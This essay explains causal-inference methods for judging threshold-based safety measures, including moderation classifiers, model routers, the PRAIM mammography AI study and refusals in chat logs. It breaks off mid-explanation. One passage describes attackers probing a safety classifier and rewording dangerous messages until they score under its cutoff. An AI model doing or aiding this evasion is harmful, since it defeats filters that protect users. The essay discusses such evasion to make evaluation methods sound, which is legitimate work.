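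When a blood test result determines who gets treated, two equally ill patients can fall on opposite sides of the threshold because of measurement error. This helps make patients near the threshold comparable. *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) bases an analysis on this error, but notes that some scores have no obvious measurement error. Arguably, these include scores from a classifier that always gives the same text the same score. The analyst then has to rely solely on the assumption that, without the measure, outcomes would change smoothly across the threshold.

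### When the rule has exceptions

*Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2025) describes a study of whether the contrast dye used in some lung scans harms the kidneys. Guidance typically recommended the scan for patients whose level of D-dimer, a marker of blood clots, was above 500 nanograms per millilitre. Goulden and colleagues compared the kidney function of patients just above and just below that cutoff.

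Doctors don't always follow guidance, and software has exceptions too. Suppose 10% of messages just below the 0.70 cutoff go to the safer model anyway because the user chose it, while 15% of those just above stay with the usual model because the customer is exempt. Crossing the cutoff then raises the share of messages sent to the safer model from 10% to 85%. If the failure rate falls from 18% to 12% at the cutoff, that 6-point drop understates the safer model's effect, because crossing the cutoff changed which model handled only 75% of messages.

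To correct for this, divide the messages near the cutoff into three kinds. Some would get the measure on either side, some on neither, and a share $\pi$ only if they score above it. Crossing the cutoff changes nothing for the first two kinds, so the jump in the outcome is $\pi$ times the average effect on the third. The jump in treatment is $\pi$ itself. Therefore

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{jump in outcome}}{\text{jump in treatment}} = \frac{-6 \text{ points}}{0.75} = -8 \text{ points}.$$

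This is the effect on messages whose treatment depends on the cutoff. The calculation assumes that crossing the cutoff never makes a message less likely to get the measure, and that crossing it affects the outcome only through the measure. A small jump in treatment also magnifies errors. If the jump were 0.05 instead of 0.75, one point of noise in the outcome would move the estimate by 20 points.

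### 412 million Facebook comments

In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) used this version of the method on 412 million public comments that adults in the United States posted on Facebook between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, so readers saw them only if they chose to display all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a second, higher threshold, warned their authors, and suspended recent offenders for a day. However, user reports could bring down a comment with a low score, and other systems could exempt one with a high score.

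The researchers took the first comment in each thread that scored within 0.05 of a threshold and counted what followed: how many more comments people posted, and how many of those Facebook hid or deleted. They did the same for each user's later activity. The main results, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| What Facebook did | Change in later comments | Change in later hidings and deletions |
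|---|---|---|
| Deleted a comment, threads with up to 20 earlier comments | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) |
| The same, ignoring the author's own later comments | −7.4 (−13.4 to −1.4) | −0.88 (−1.53 to −0.22) |
| Deleted a first-time offender's comment, next 7 days | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| The same, next 28 days | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) |
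| Hid a comment, threads with up to 20 earlier comments | +0.7 (−1.9 to 3.4) | +0.02 (−0.10 to 0.14) |
| Hid a first-time offender's comment, next 7 days | −0.6 (−1.4 to 0.3) | +0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) |

In short threads, deletion seems to have cut later comments by nearly half and later hidings or deletions by nearly two-thirds, compared with averages of 27.7 and 1.5 in threads just below the deletion threshold. Much of the drop in hidings and deletions may be due to people commenting less, because the rate per hundred comments fell less sharply, from about 5.4 to 3.8. In longer threads the estimates were too imprecise to be useful, with an interval for later comments that ran from 83 fewer to 169 more.

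Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that first-time offenders gradually returned to commenting but continued to break fewer rules. The evidence for the return is weak, because the 28-day interval for comments is wide enough to be consistent with no recovery from the initial drop.

Hiding had no detectable effect, even though the estimate drew on more than 860,000 short threads. Its interval excludes any effect close to that of deletion. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, found something similar in two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In the second trial, Nextdoor hid posts and comments with a toxicity score of 0.70 or more from half of 100,000 users. Those users saw 95% fewer offensive posts, but they visited and posted about as much as the others and wrote no fewer offensive comments.

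The two null results concern slightly different effects, because Nextdoor randomised readers, while the Facebook study followed the threads and authors whose comments Facebook hid. Offensive comments were also so rare on Nextdoor that the trial could have missed a fall of nearly half, according to the researchers' own sensitivity estimate.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues checked whether users had adjusted their comments to stay just under a threshold, which would have left a pile of scores below it and a gap above. Neither a plot nor a formal test showed this pattern. The researchers also repeated the analysis on comments and interventions from before the scored comment, which Facebook's action could not have changed. None of these 48 comparisons was statistically significant. Modest changes to the width of the window made little difference to the four estimates they plotted.

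### Away from the cutoff

These estimates apply only at Facebook's two thresholds. They don't measure the effect of deleting an explicit death threat that scores 0.99, or the effect hiding would have if Facebook started it at a higher score. In the example with the safer model, the effect at 0.70 was −10 points. At 0.99 it might be −25 because more replies can go wrong, or zero because determined attackers defeat both models, and the data around 0.70 are compatible with either.

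This limit matters most for cautious filters. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. If a company sets a cutoff low enough to catch nearly everything dangerous, many of the requests near the cutoff will be harmless. Comparing those requests would mainly measure the inconvenience to legitimate users and provide little evidence about the attacks the filter is meant to stop.

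Companies also change their rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%. An estimate from the old boundary might describe requests that the safeguards no longer block.

A paired test may be possible for requests far above the cutoff. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and approved organisations can use Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical work that Fable's safeguards restrict. An organisation with access to both could send each the same flagged prompts. Comparing the responses would show how much capability the safeguards remove, but not how much harm they prevent.

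It is also hard to isolate a measure's effect when several measures share one cutoff. Facebook's deletions came with a warning, and comments just below the deletion threshold were usually hidden already. The study therefore compares deletion plus a warning with hiding. Grüning and Katsaros suspect that the message to the commenter matters most, since hiding gives commenters no sign that anything has happened. The Facebook data can't separate the warning's effect from the deletion's because both started at the same score.

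### Users who respond to the rule

Users can influence their scores without biasing the comparison, as long as they can't control the scores precisely. Someone who tones down a message doesn't know whether it will score 0.69 or 0.71. But an attacker who can test messages against the classifier can rewrite each one until it passes.

Suppose 1,000 messages fall just below the cutoff and 1,000 just above it. In each group, 200 messages come from attackers and 800 from ordinary users. The usual model fails on 60% of the attackers' messages and 10% of the others, or 20% overall, and the safer model again halves these rates. Now the 200 attackers above the cutoff rephrase their messages to slip under it, without making them any less dangerous. The failure rate becomes 26.7% below the cutoff and 5% above it, so the safer model appears to reduce failures by 21.7 percentage points instead of 10. An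 evaluator could detect this particular trick from the counts, since there would be 1,200 messages below the cutoff and only 800 above it.

Counting the cases on each side of the cutoff doesn't reveal every problem. A service may score a conversation after each message, and an analyst may then use its highest score. Suppose the cutoff is 0.70, and a conversation that first scores 0.70 gets the safer model. The model calms the user, so the second score is 0.65 instead of 0.85. The highest score is still 0.70, so the analyst treats the conversation as borderline. If a conversation starts at 0.69 and rises to 0.85, the analyst doesn't count it as borderline. The borderline cases on the treated side therefore include more conversations that would have got worse without the safer model.

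Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, analyses this problem for hospital alerts. In one worked example, an alert that lowers patients' risk by four percentage points appears to raise it by one point. A test for bunching finds nothing because the alert lowers some later scores and raises others, and these changes cancel out in the counts. Narrowing the window around the cutoff doesn't remove the bias, but using each patient's first score does, provided that early and late alerts work equally well.

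People may also react to the existence of a rule, whichever side of its cutoff they fall on. If users hear that a chatbot reroutes talk of self-harm, some may stop mentioning it. Regression discontinuity misses this reaction because people on both sides of the cutoff are subject to the same rule. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (Imai, Nishida and Okamoto, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using an experiment in Malawi that randomly chose which pupils could win a scholarship of about $10 by finishing in the top 15% in an exam.

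For sixth-graders at the cutoff, winning the money raised later test scores by an estimated 0.42 on the study's scale, but competing for it lowered them by an estimated 1.07. Imai and colleagues suggest that the demanding target discouraged pupils. The estimated net effect is −0.66, but the interval runs from −1.67 to 0.71 and so includes zero. Separating the two effects also requires an assumption, the simplest form of which is that the contest did not change the pupils' ranking.

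### Adding chance to the rule

A chatbot company could copy the Malawi design by giving each user a randomly chosen cutoff and keeping it for the whole test. Comparing everyone with a cutoff of 0.60 to everyone with a cutoff of 0.80 would measure the full effect of the stricter rule, including any change in what people write. This comparison needs no assumption about rankings, because the cutoffs are assigned at random.

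Alternatively, the company could draw a new cutoff for every conversation. If the cutoff is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.60 and 0.80, a conversation that scores 0.65 gets the measure with probability 1/4, and one that scores 0.75 with probability 3/4. This restores overlap between 0.60 and 0.80, while conversations outside that range still follow the fixed rule.

When the probabilities differ between conversations, the analyst can divide each result by its probability, as in the thousand-conversation example. This correction is known as inverse-propensity weighting. Suppose a router handles 10,000 conversations, and the safer model once more halves the failure rate at every level of risk:

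| Risk score | Conversations | Probability of safer model | Safer model: failures | Reweighted | Usual model: failures | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 8,000 | 0.05 | 2 of 400 | 2/0.05 = 40 | 76 of 7,600 | 76/0.95 = 80 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 10 of 200 | 10/0.20 = 50 | 80 of 800 | 80/0.80 = 100 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 600 | 0.80 | 48 of 480 | 48/0.80 = 60 | 24 of 120 | 24/0.20 = 120 |
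| 0.9 and above | 400 | 0.95 | 95 of 380 | 95/0.95 = 100 | 10 of 20 | 10/0.05 = 200 |

In the raw log the safer model fails in 10.6% of its conversations and the usual model in 2.2%. After reweighting, the safer model would fail in 250 of the 10,000 conversations and the usual model in 500, so the average effect is −2.5 points. The method works because, among conversations with the same recorded features $X$, chance alone decides which model answers. If $e(X)$ is the logged probability of the safer model, then

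$$E\!\left[\frac{A\,Y}{e(X)} \,\middle|\, X\right] = \frac{e(X)\,E[Y(1) \mid X]}{e(X)} = E[Y(1) \mid X].$$

The same argument applies to the usual model, with $1-e(X)$ as the divisor. The router can record these probabilities exactly, whereas the analyst has to estimate them when people choose the cases.

The 20 conversations in the riskiest group that went to the usual model account for about three-quarters of the variance in that model's estimated failure rate of 5.0%. The company could reduce this variance by sending more high-risk users to the usual model, but that would expose more of them to bad replies.

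Even the mild lottery in the table leads to more expected failures than a fixed cutoff at 0.70. It withholds the safer model from 140 conversations above the cutoff, which adds 17 expected failures, and gives it to 600 conversations below, which prevents 12. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues warn that leaving some comments that incite violence unmoderated could hurt people, and that malicious users might exploit the randomisation. A company could instead apply the measure to every case above the cutoff and to a random selection of cases below it. It would then learn the effect for those milder cases but not for the most dangerous ones.

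### Testing a new router on an old log

The reweighted columns can also be used to predict the results of routers that nobody has built. With a fixed cutoff at 0.70, the usual model would handle the first two bands and the safer model the other two, for a total of 80 + 100 + 60 + 100 = 340 failures. Moving the cutoff to 0.50 would reduce this to 290.

Frauen and colleagues argue that developers should treat model routing as a causal problem of this kind. The query is the confounder, the chosen model is the treatment, and the outcome is a measure of usefulness, such as a preference score minus a penalty for delay. Developers train new routers on logs from earlier ones, so a router that simply picks the models with the best average scores in the log can inherit the earlier router's selection bias.

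For the estimation itself, Frauen and colleagues recommend double machine learning. This method predicts both the outcome and the assignment from the context, then estimates the effect from what the predictions leave unexplained. With logged probabilities the second prediction is unnecessary, and the doubt about whether the transcript contains everything that influenced the router disappears. If $m(X)$ is the predicted chance that the usual model fails, the analyst can estimate its overall failure rate as

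$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[ m(X_i) + \frac{1-A_i}{1-e(X_i)}\,\big(Y_i - m(X_i)\big) \right].$$

Good predictions reduce the noise because the large weights then multiply small errors. Even bad predictions don't bias the result if the analyst has trained the predictor on other conversations, because the weighted errors correct them on average.

Reweighting can't fix a bad outcome measure. Frauen and colleagues give the example of an AI judge biased towards long replies. If the safer model writes longer replies, the judge will favour it in every row of the table.

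### Rules with several inputs

Real routers may combine several scores and use a fixed rule for most users and a lottery for a few. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, offer a single method that covers all these arrangements. They replace the propensity score with an approximate version, the average probability of getting the measure among inputs close to the case's own. With a fixed cutoff of 0.70 and a neighbourhood of 0.05 on either side, a message that scores 0.69 has an approximate score of 0.4, because 40% of its neighbourhood, from 0.64 to 0.74, lies above the cutoff. A message that scores 0.50 has an approximate score of 0. Researchers can learn the effect from the data only where the approximate score stays strictly between 0 and 1 as the neighbourhood shrinks, which happens at the boundary of a fixed rule and everywhere a lottery applies.

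An analyst can change each case's inputs slightly at random many times, run the rule on each version and average the results, then compare cases while adjusting for that average. The analyst doesn't need to work out the shape of the boundary, which could be complicated if a router weighs separate scores for self-harm, cybersecurity and biology.

Narita and Yata applied this to American hospitals, which received emergency funding during the COVID-19 pandemic under a rule based on their characteristics. In a plain regression, each extra million dollars appeared to let a hospital take 5.58 more COVID-19 patients. After they adjusted for the approximate score, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients, so the apparent benefit came largely from differences between the hospitals that qualified and those that did not. Narita and Yata conclude that the money had little or no effect.

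The method requires an analyst who can run the rule, usually someone inside the company. Outsiders may hear only that the assignment was as good as random, for example because the service switched models whenever its servers were busy. Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, objects to treating such assignment as equivalent to randomisation. She contrasts Texas state senators, who drew slips of paper from a bowl to decide the length of their terms, with Copenhagen, where officials picked four of fifteen districts to try out local government because those four seemed representative of the city. Anyone can calculate the probabilities in the Texas case, but nobody knows what chance each Copenhagen district had of being picked, so an analyst has no probability to divide by.

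## What if people choose the cases and know something about them?

When people choose which cases get a measure, the analyst can try to use those choices to estimate each case's probability of getting it, but this works only if the records include what the people knew when they chose.

One of the best-documented examples comes from medicine. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, evaluated an AI tool that helps radiologists find breast cancer. Evaluating this tool poses the same statistical problem as evaluating an AI safety measure, because the radiologists decided whether to use it after seeing information about the case. The tool's software stored much of that information.

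The study, known as PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In German screening, two radiologists read each woman's scan independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague in a consensus conference, where they can decide to recall the woman for further tests. The 119 radiologists in PRAIM could report each scan in their usual software or in a viewer made by the Berlin company Vara.

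Vara's viewer tags the least suspicious scans, nearly 60% of the total, as "normal". Radiologists first read the most suspicious 1.5% unaided, and if they judge one of these scans unsuspicious, a "safety net" alert marks the worrying area and prompts them to reconsider. Eisemann and colleagues put a scan in the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists reported it in Vara's viewer. The AI group had 260,739 scans and the control group had 201,079.

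### How the choice became biased

The "normal" tags appeared in the viewer's worklist, so radiologists saw them before opening a scan. The viewer also had a tab that listed only the tagged scans, for faster reading. Some radiologists worked through that tab and then switched to their usual software for the other scans.

They had two practical reasons. At a consensus conference, it was easier to display everyone's annotations if all the readers had used the same software. The AI viewer also lacked synchronised zoom, which enlarges all four images of a scan at once, until an update during the study added it. Both reasons apply mainly to suspicious scans. The researchers had not anticipated this habit and learned of it from feedback sessions with radiologists during data collection.

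In the AI group, 59.4% of scans had the "normal" tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. This difference matters because the tag very strongly predicts whether radiologists find cancer. They found it in 0.17 of every 1,000 tagged scans and 14.2 of every 1,000 untagged ones, so the AI group, with more tagged scans, had fewer cancers to find.

We can estimate this bias as we did for the thousand conversations. Radiologists in the control group found 12.5 cancers per 1,000 untagged scans and 0.23 per 1,000 tagged ones. At those rates, they would have found 5.2 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group's mix of tagged and untagged scans, compared with the 6.0 they found in their own. The selection bias is therefore about −0.75 per 1,000. The AI group's actual detection rate was 0.46 per 1,000 higher than the control group's, so if the tag were the only confounder, the effect on the treated would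 be about +1.21 per 1,000.

The habit also meant that the AI could affect the control group. A radiologist who has just finished the "normal" tab knows that the AI did not tag any of the remaining scans. If this made radiologists more alert when they returned to their usual software, the control group also benefited from the AI, and the comparison understates its effect.

### Which arrows are missing?

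Eisemann and colleagues drew a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. In their graph, cancer influences the AI's tag, which influences the choice of viewer. Cancer also influences whether radiologists detect cancer, so the choice of viewer and the detection of cancer would be related even if the viewer had no effect on detection.

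An analyst can't adjust for cancer itself, because the records show only the cancers that somebody found. But adjusting for the tag is enough if cancer influences the choice of viewer only through the tag. The second confounder in the graph is the "reader set", the particular two or three radiologists who read a scan. Radiologists differ in how much they like using AI and in how good they are at finding cancer. The main analysis adjusts for both the tag and the reader set.

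The graph has no arrow from a scan's appearance to the choice of viewer, which is questionable. A scan's group depended on which software the radiologists used to submit their reports, so a radiologist could open a scan in the AI viewer, notice a shadow and switch to the other software to use its zoom. The untagged scans in the control group would then contain more cancers than those in the AI group, and the AI would look less useful than it is.

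The researchers tested 12 statistical predictions of their graph, and the data were consistent with all of them. But adding an arrow to a causal graph can only remove predictions of this kind, so a graph with the extra arrow would have passed too. The researchers also added this analysis in October 2024, twenty months after the study's last scan, according to the revision log of *Code & supporting documents for "Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection"* (Eisemann and Baltus, 2024).

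The published counts suggest a bias in the opposite direction. Among untagged scans, 3.7% in the AI group were suspicious enough to trigger an alert, compared with 3.3% in the control group, a difference of about four per 1,000. If a quarter of such scans showed cancer, the AI group would have had about one more cancer to find per 1,000 scans. The AI group's detection rate among untagged scans was about three per 1,000 higher (15.7 against 12.5), so the extra cancer could explain a third of the difference.

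Differences between reader sets may explain the imbalance. If so, the main analysis already accounts for it. Other researchers can check this because the public PRAIM dataset records whether each scan in both groups passed the alert threshold.

### Estimating the propensity score

To estimate each scan's propensity score $e$, Eisemann and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. In its simplest form, their model is

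$$\log\frac{e}{1-e} = \alpha_r + \beta T,$$

where $T$ is 1 if the scan has the "normal" tag and 0 otherwise. The number $\alpha_r$ is high for reader sets that usually chose the AI viewer and low for those that rarely did.

Some reader sets hardly ever used the viewer and others nearly always did, so some propensity scores were close to 0 or 1. Inverse-propensity weighting would then let a few scans dominate the result.

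The researchers therefore used overlap weighting, which weights each scan by the estimated probability that it would have ended up in the other group. A scan in the AI group gets the weight $1-e$, and a scan in the control group gets $e$, so no scan can count more than once. The estimated effect is the difference between the weighted averages:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{\sum_i (1-e_i)A_iY_i}{\sum_i (1-e_i)A_i} - \frac{\sum_i e_i(1-A_i)Y_i}{\sum_i e_i(1-A_i)}.$$

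This removes the difference in mix because the two groups have about the same total weight at each score. Among $n$ scans with the same score $e$, about $ne$ are in the AI group, each with weight $1-e$, and about $n(1-e)$ are in the control group, each with weight $e$, so each group's weights total about $ne(1-e)$. If the scores come from a logistic regression, the weighted groups match exactly on the average of every feature in the model. *Application of Causal Inference to Establish Assay Effect* notes this property and uses the method to compare two laboratory tests of vaccine response.

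Suppose three pairs of radiologists each read 1,000 scans, and the AI viewer has no effect on how many women they recall:

| Pair | Propensity score | Recalls per 1,000 | AI viewer: scans | Weighted | Usual software: scans | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 60 | 900 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| B | 0.5 | 40 | 500 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| C | 0.1 | 20 | 100 | 90 | 900 | 90 |

Before weighting, the recall rate is 50.7 per 1,000 with the AI viewer and 29.3 without it, because the pair that recalls the most women also likes the viewer best. After weighting, both rates are 40.

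The weighting also changes which scans the result describes. Pair B read a third of the scans but supplies 58% of the weight. Overlap weighting estimates the average effect mainly for cases that could easily have ended up in either group. *Patient backgrounds and outcomes of mechanically ventilated children*, a Japanese study that used the same method, calls these the "overlap population". In PRAIM, only 325 of the 547 reader sets contributed scans to both groups. The other 222 get almost no weight, so the study provides little evidence about how the viewer would work for radiologists who always or never chose it.

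### What the adjustment changed

The table shows the PRAIM results per 1,000 women. The middle row applies overlap weights for the tag alone to the published counts.

| Adjusted for | Cancers: AI group | Cancers: control group | Recalls: AI group | Recalls: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4 | 6.0 | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| The "normal" tag | 7.0 | 5.6 | 47.2 | 36.8 |
| The tag and the reader set | 6.7 | 5.7 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

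The AI group had more recalls than the control group before adjustment, but slightly fewer after full adjustment. Adjusting for the tag alone widens the gap in recalls, so the reversal must come from adjusting for the reader sets. The most likely explanation is that radiologists who recalled many women also tended to use the AI viewer, like pair A in the example.

The adjusted difference in recalls is −2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.5% to +1.7%, so the data don't show that AI reduced recalls. The evidence on detection is stronger. The raw difference of 7.7% became 17.6% after adjustment, with an interval from 5.7% to 30.8%.

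More than half of the increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and might never do so. Radiologists found 1.4 such cases per 1,000 women with AI and 0.8 without. For invasive cancers the rates were 5.2 and 4.8, and the confidence interval for that difference includes zero. Some of the extra detections may therefore have led to unnecessary treatment, as Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge.

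The safety-net alerts provide some evidence that doesn't depend on comparing the two groups. Radiologists saw an alert on 2,233 scans and changed their minds on 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the estimated effect of 1.0. The second radiologist may have spotted some of these cancers without help, and one suspicious reading is enough to bring a scan to the consensus conference. Eisemann and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that these cancers "would have been missed otherwise".

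The "normal" tags may also have done some harm. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the tagged scans, about 16 fewer than they would have found at the control group's rate. They spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged scans and 67 on others, and may have trusted the tag too much. But the two groups had only 45 such cancers between them, and this comparison doesn't adjust for the reader sets.

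The main result for detection held up when the researchers changed the analysis. Adding age, breast density, screening round and the presence of a supervising radiologist to the model left the estimate at 17.6%. Adjusting for individual radiologists instead of reader sets gave 19.0%. Comparing scans within each combination of tag and reader set gave similar results without relying on the logistic model. But all these analyses use recorded information, so none would reveal the influence of a factor that nobody recorded.

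### Does the placebo analysis rule out hidden bias?

Eisemann and colleagues also ran a placebo analysis, which replaces the real measure with one that can't have an effect, so that any apparent effect signals bias. The placebo appeared to change cancer detection by 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. They interpret this as indicating "no residual confounding".

The interval is too wide to support that conclusion. It is compatible with a bias of 11.6%, which would reduce the estimated benefit from 17.6% to about 5%, and with a bias of −9.9%, which would raise it to about 31%. The placebo result gives no sign of bias, but it could easily have missed a bias half as large as the effect.

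An analyst could treat the placebo result as a measure of the remaining bias and subtract it from the main result. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the corrected benefit is about 17%, with an interval from roughly 0% to 36%. The evidence for a benefit then looks much weaker than in the main analysis.

A precise placebo analysis can also miss bias from unrecorded confounders. If analysts assign the placebo at random, or simulate it from the recorded tags and reader sets, nothing hidden can influence the assignment. The result would then show that the method corrects for the two recorded confounders, but not whether radiologists also reacted to something in the scans. The simulations the researchers used to choose overlap weighting have the same limitation, because they can only show that a method removes the kind of bias programmed into them.

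These doubts matter more because the product's maker, Vara, helped run the study. The article lists Vara among its authors' affiliations, and HealthCapital's *AI-Supported Mammography Revolutionizes Breast Cancer Detection* attributes the study to Vara and the University of Lübeck. Vara collected the data as part of its routine monitoring of the product. The University of Lübeck's *PRAIM* project page lists the funding as "Industrial Collaboration". According to Vara's website, one of the authors, Gerold Hecht, sat on the advisory board that supervised the study.

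The researchers also had to choose their method of adjustment after the original plan failed, and that method more than doubled the apparent benefit. I don't think this is a reason to dismiss the result, because the AI group did have fewer suspicious scans, so the direction of the correction makes sense, and the data and code are public. But the result would be more convincing if researchers with no connection to Vara reanalysed the data, especially if they adjusted for the alert threshold.

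### How does PRAIM compare with a randomised trial?

A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI software, Transpara, scored each scan from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

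MASAI found more cancers with AI, as PRAIM did. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, compare the later results with PRAIM's:

| | MASAI | PRAIM, adjusted |
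|---|---|---|
| How women came to have AI-supported reading | Random assignment | Radiologists' choice, scan by scan |
| Cancers per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Ratio of detection rates (95% interval) | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) | 1.18 (1.06 to 1.31) |
| Ratio of recall rates (95% interval) | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) | 0.97 (0.94 to 1.02) |

The final MASAI results compare rates of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening missed them. This rate is a better test of screening than the number of cancers found, because finding more harmless cancers would not lower it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

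The ratio is 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its goal of showing that AI did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, but it did not establish that AI reduces them. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Together, the two studies make it more credible that AI support can help radiologists find more cancers. But they don't show whether PRAIM's adjustment worked, because the true effects may differ. MASAI used different software and replaced the second radiologist for most scans, while PRAIM kept both radiologists and often only one of them used the AI viewer. The women in MASAI were also younger, with a median age of about 54 versus 58. If Vara's viewer really increased detection by only 5% and hidden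 bias inflated the rate by another 12%, PRAIM would still have reported an increase of about 18% and appeared to agree with MASAI.

The comparison is also too imprecise to rule out a considerable bias, even if AI support had identical effects in both programmes. If we accept both intervals as reported, PRAIM's ratio could be anywhere from 25% lower than MASAI's to 11% higher. A clear disagreement between the studies would not have proved that PRAIM was biased, either. To test the adjustment itself, researchers would need to randomise the use of Vara's viewer at some of the same sites.

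Ciurescu and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence from PRAIM and four other non-randomised studies as very low, and that of the evidence from MASAI as moderate. Their main concern about PRAIM is that radiologists who chose AI may differ from those who did not. The study's design reduces this problem, because radiologists chose scan by scan and the analysis compares scans within the same reader sets. A more serious concern is that radiologists may have chosen differently for scans that looked worrying.

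They also suspect confounding because the non-randomised studies together show a larger increase in detection (22%) than the three randomised or paired trials (13%). But MASAI, the only randomised trial among the three, found a 29% increase, and PRAIM's one known bias made AI look worse.

### Recording what the chooser saw

PRAIM's researchers could adjust for the tag only because the software had computed and stored it for every scan, including those that radiologists read without AI. If Vara had stored the tag only for scans reported in its own viewer, the researchers could not have compared tagged scans read with AI to tagged scans read without it.

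AI companies could easily lose the equivalent information. Suppose moderators at a chatbot company can switch a conversation to a safer model, and a dashboard labels some conversations "low risk". To estimate the effect of switching, the company needs to know what label the moderator saw for every conversation, including those the moderator didn't switch. If an analyst recomputes the labels months later, they may not match what the moderator saw, because the classifier may have changed in the meantime, as Vara's AI models did three times during PRAIM.

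The log should also record the rest of the display, such as the list order, any preview of the text and any filters the moderator had on. It should identify the moderator, since some will switch far more often than others. It should include the underlying risk score too, because two conversations without a "low risk" label can differ greatly in risk, just as untagged scans did.

This works best when moderators choose from the dashboard alone. Once they open a conversation, they may, like the engineer who picked "typical" prompts, react to details that the log doesn't record. The company could ask moderators to choose before they read, and log any later change separately. Analysts would then compare conversations by the first choice, even if the moderator later switched. But moderators might make worse first choices this way, so a company may not want this rule for conversations where someone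 could be in danger.

Evaluators should also talk to the people who choose the cases, preferably in a short pilot before the main study. A log might show that moderators rarely switch long conversations to the safer model, but only a moderator can explain that the model loads slowly on them. In PRAIM, a missing zoom function affected which scans went into which group, and few analysts would have thought to include that in a causal graph.

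## Can the randomness in a model's replies replace a coin toss?

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next piece of text and drawing one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely options. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal one time and an answer the next, and the draw doesn't depend on who the user is. An evaluator who wants to know how refusals affect users could treat these draws as coin tosses already made.

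*RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"; Kireyev, 2026) used this idea to estimate, from public logs of conversations with 15 models, whether refusals drive users away.

A company could measure the effect of refusals more directly by overriding them at random, but it would then have to answer risky requests on purpose. Randomly refusing requests that the model would have answered is safer, but it measures the effect on different and mostly harmless prompts. Many firms can't run either test well. Those that make companion apps and customer-service bots often rent a model from a provider and can't control what it refuses. Switching providers would change the refusals, but also the quality, style and speed of the replies. Nor can anyone run these tests on past users, such as the first people to use GPT-4 in 2023.

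### From a chat log to similar prompts

Kireyev used conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, collected on a public demonstration site where people tried different models in 2023, and WildChat, collected from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. A conversation counts as treated ($A = 1$) if the model's first reply is a refusal. The outcome is whether the user then sends another message, so here $Y = 1$ means that the user continued, not that a reply failed.

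A second language model labelled each first reply as a refusal or not. The recorded features $X$ both describe the user's first message. One is an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The other is a score from OpenAI's moderation tool for how risky the message looks. Kireyev kept only conversations that scored above 0.01, because models seldom refuse the rest.

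The simplest analysis pairs each refused prompt with a near-duplicate that the same model answered. For example, two users sent the open model Vicuna-13b the same request for a gangster's speech to his "younger brothers". The model refused one user, who left, and answered the other, who continued. Such exact duplicates are rare. Among Vicuna-13b's 537 refused prompts, Kireyev found only 61 pairs with similar embeddings and moderation scores. Matching on the moderation score alone gives more pairs, but one of them combined "Write a python code to destroy world" with an exam question about a facial nerve.

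### Two chances to be right

Kireyev's main analysis uses all the risky conversations. It needs two predictions for each one. The first, $m(X)$, is the chance that the user would continue if the model answered. The second is the propensity score $e(X)$, here the chance that the model refuses. With $n_1$ refused conversations, the estimated effect on the treated is

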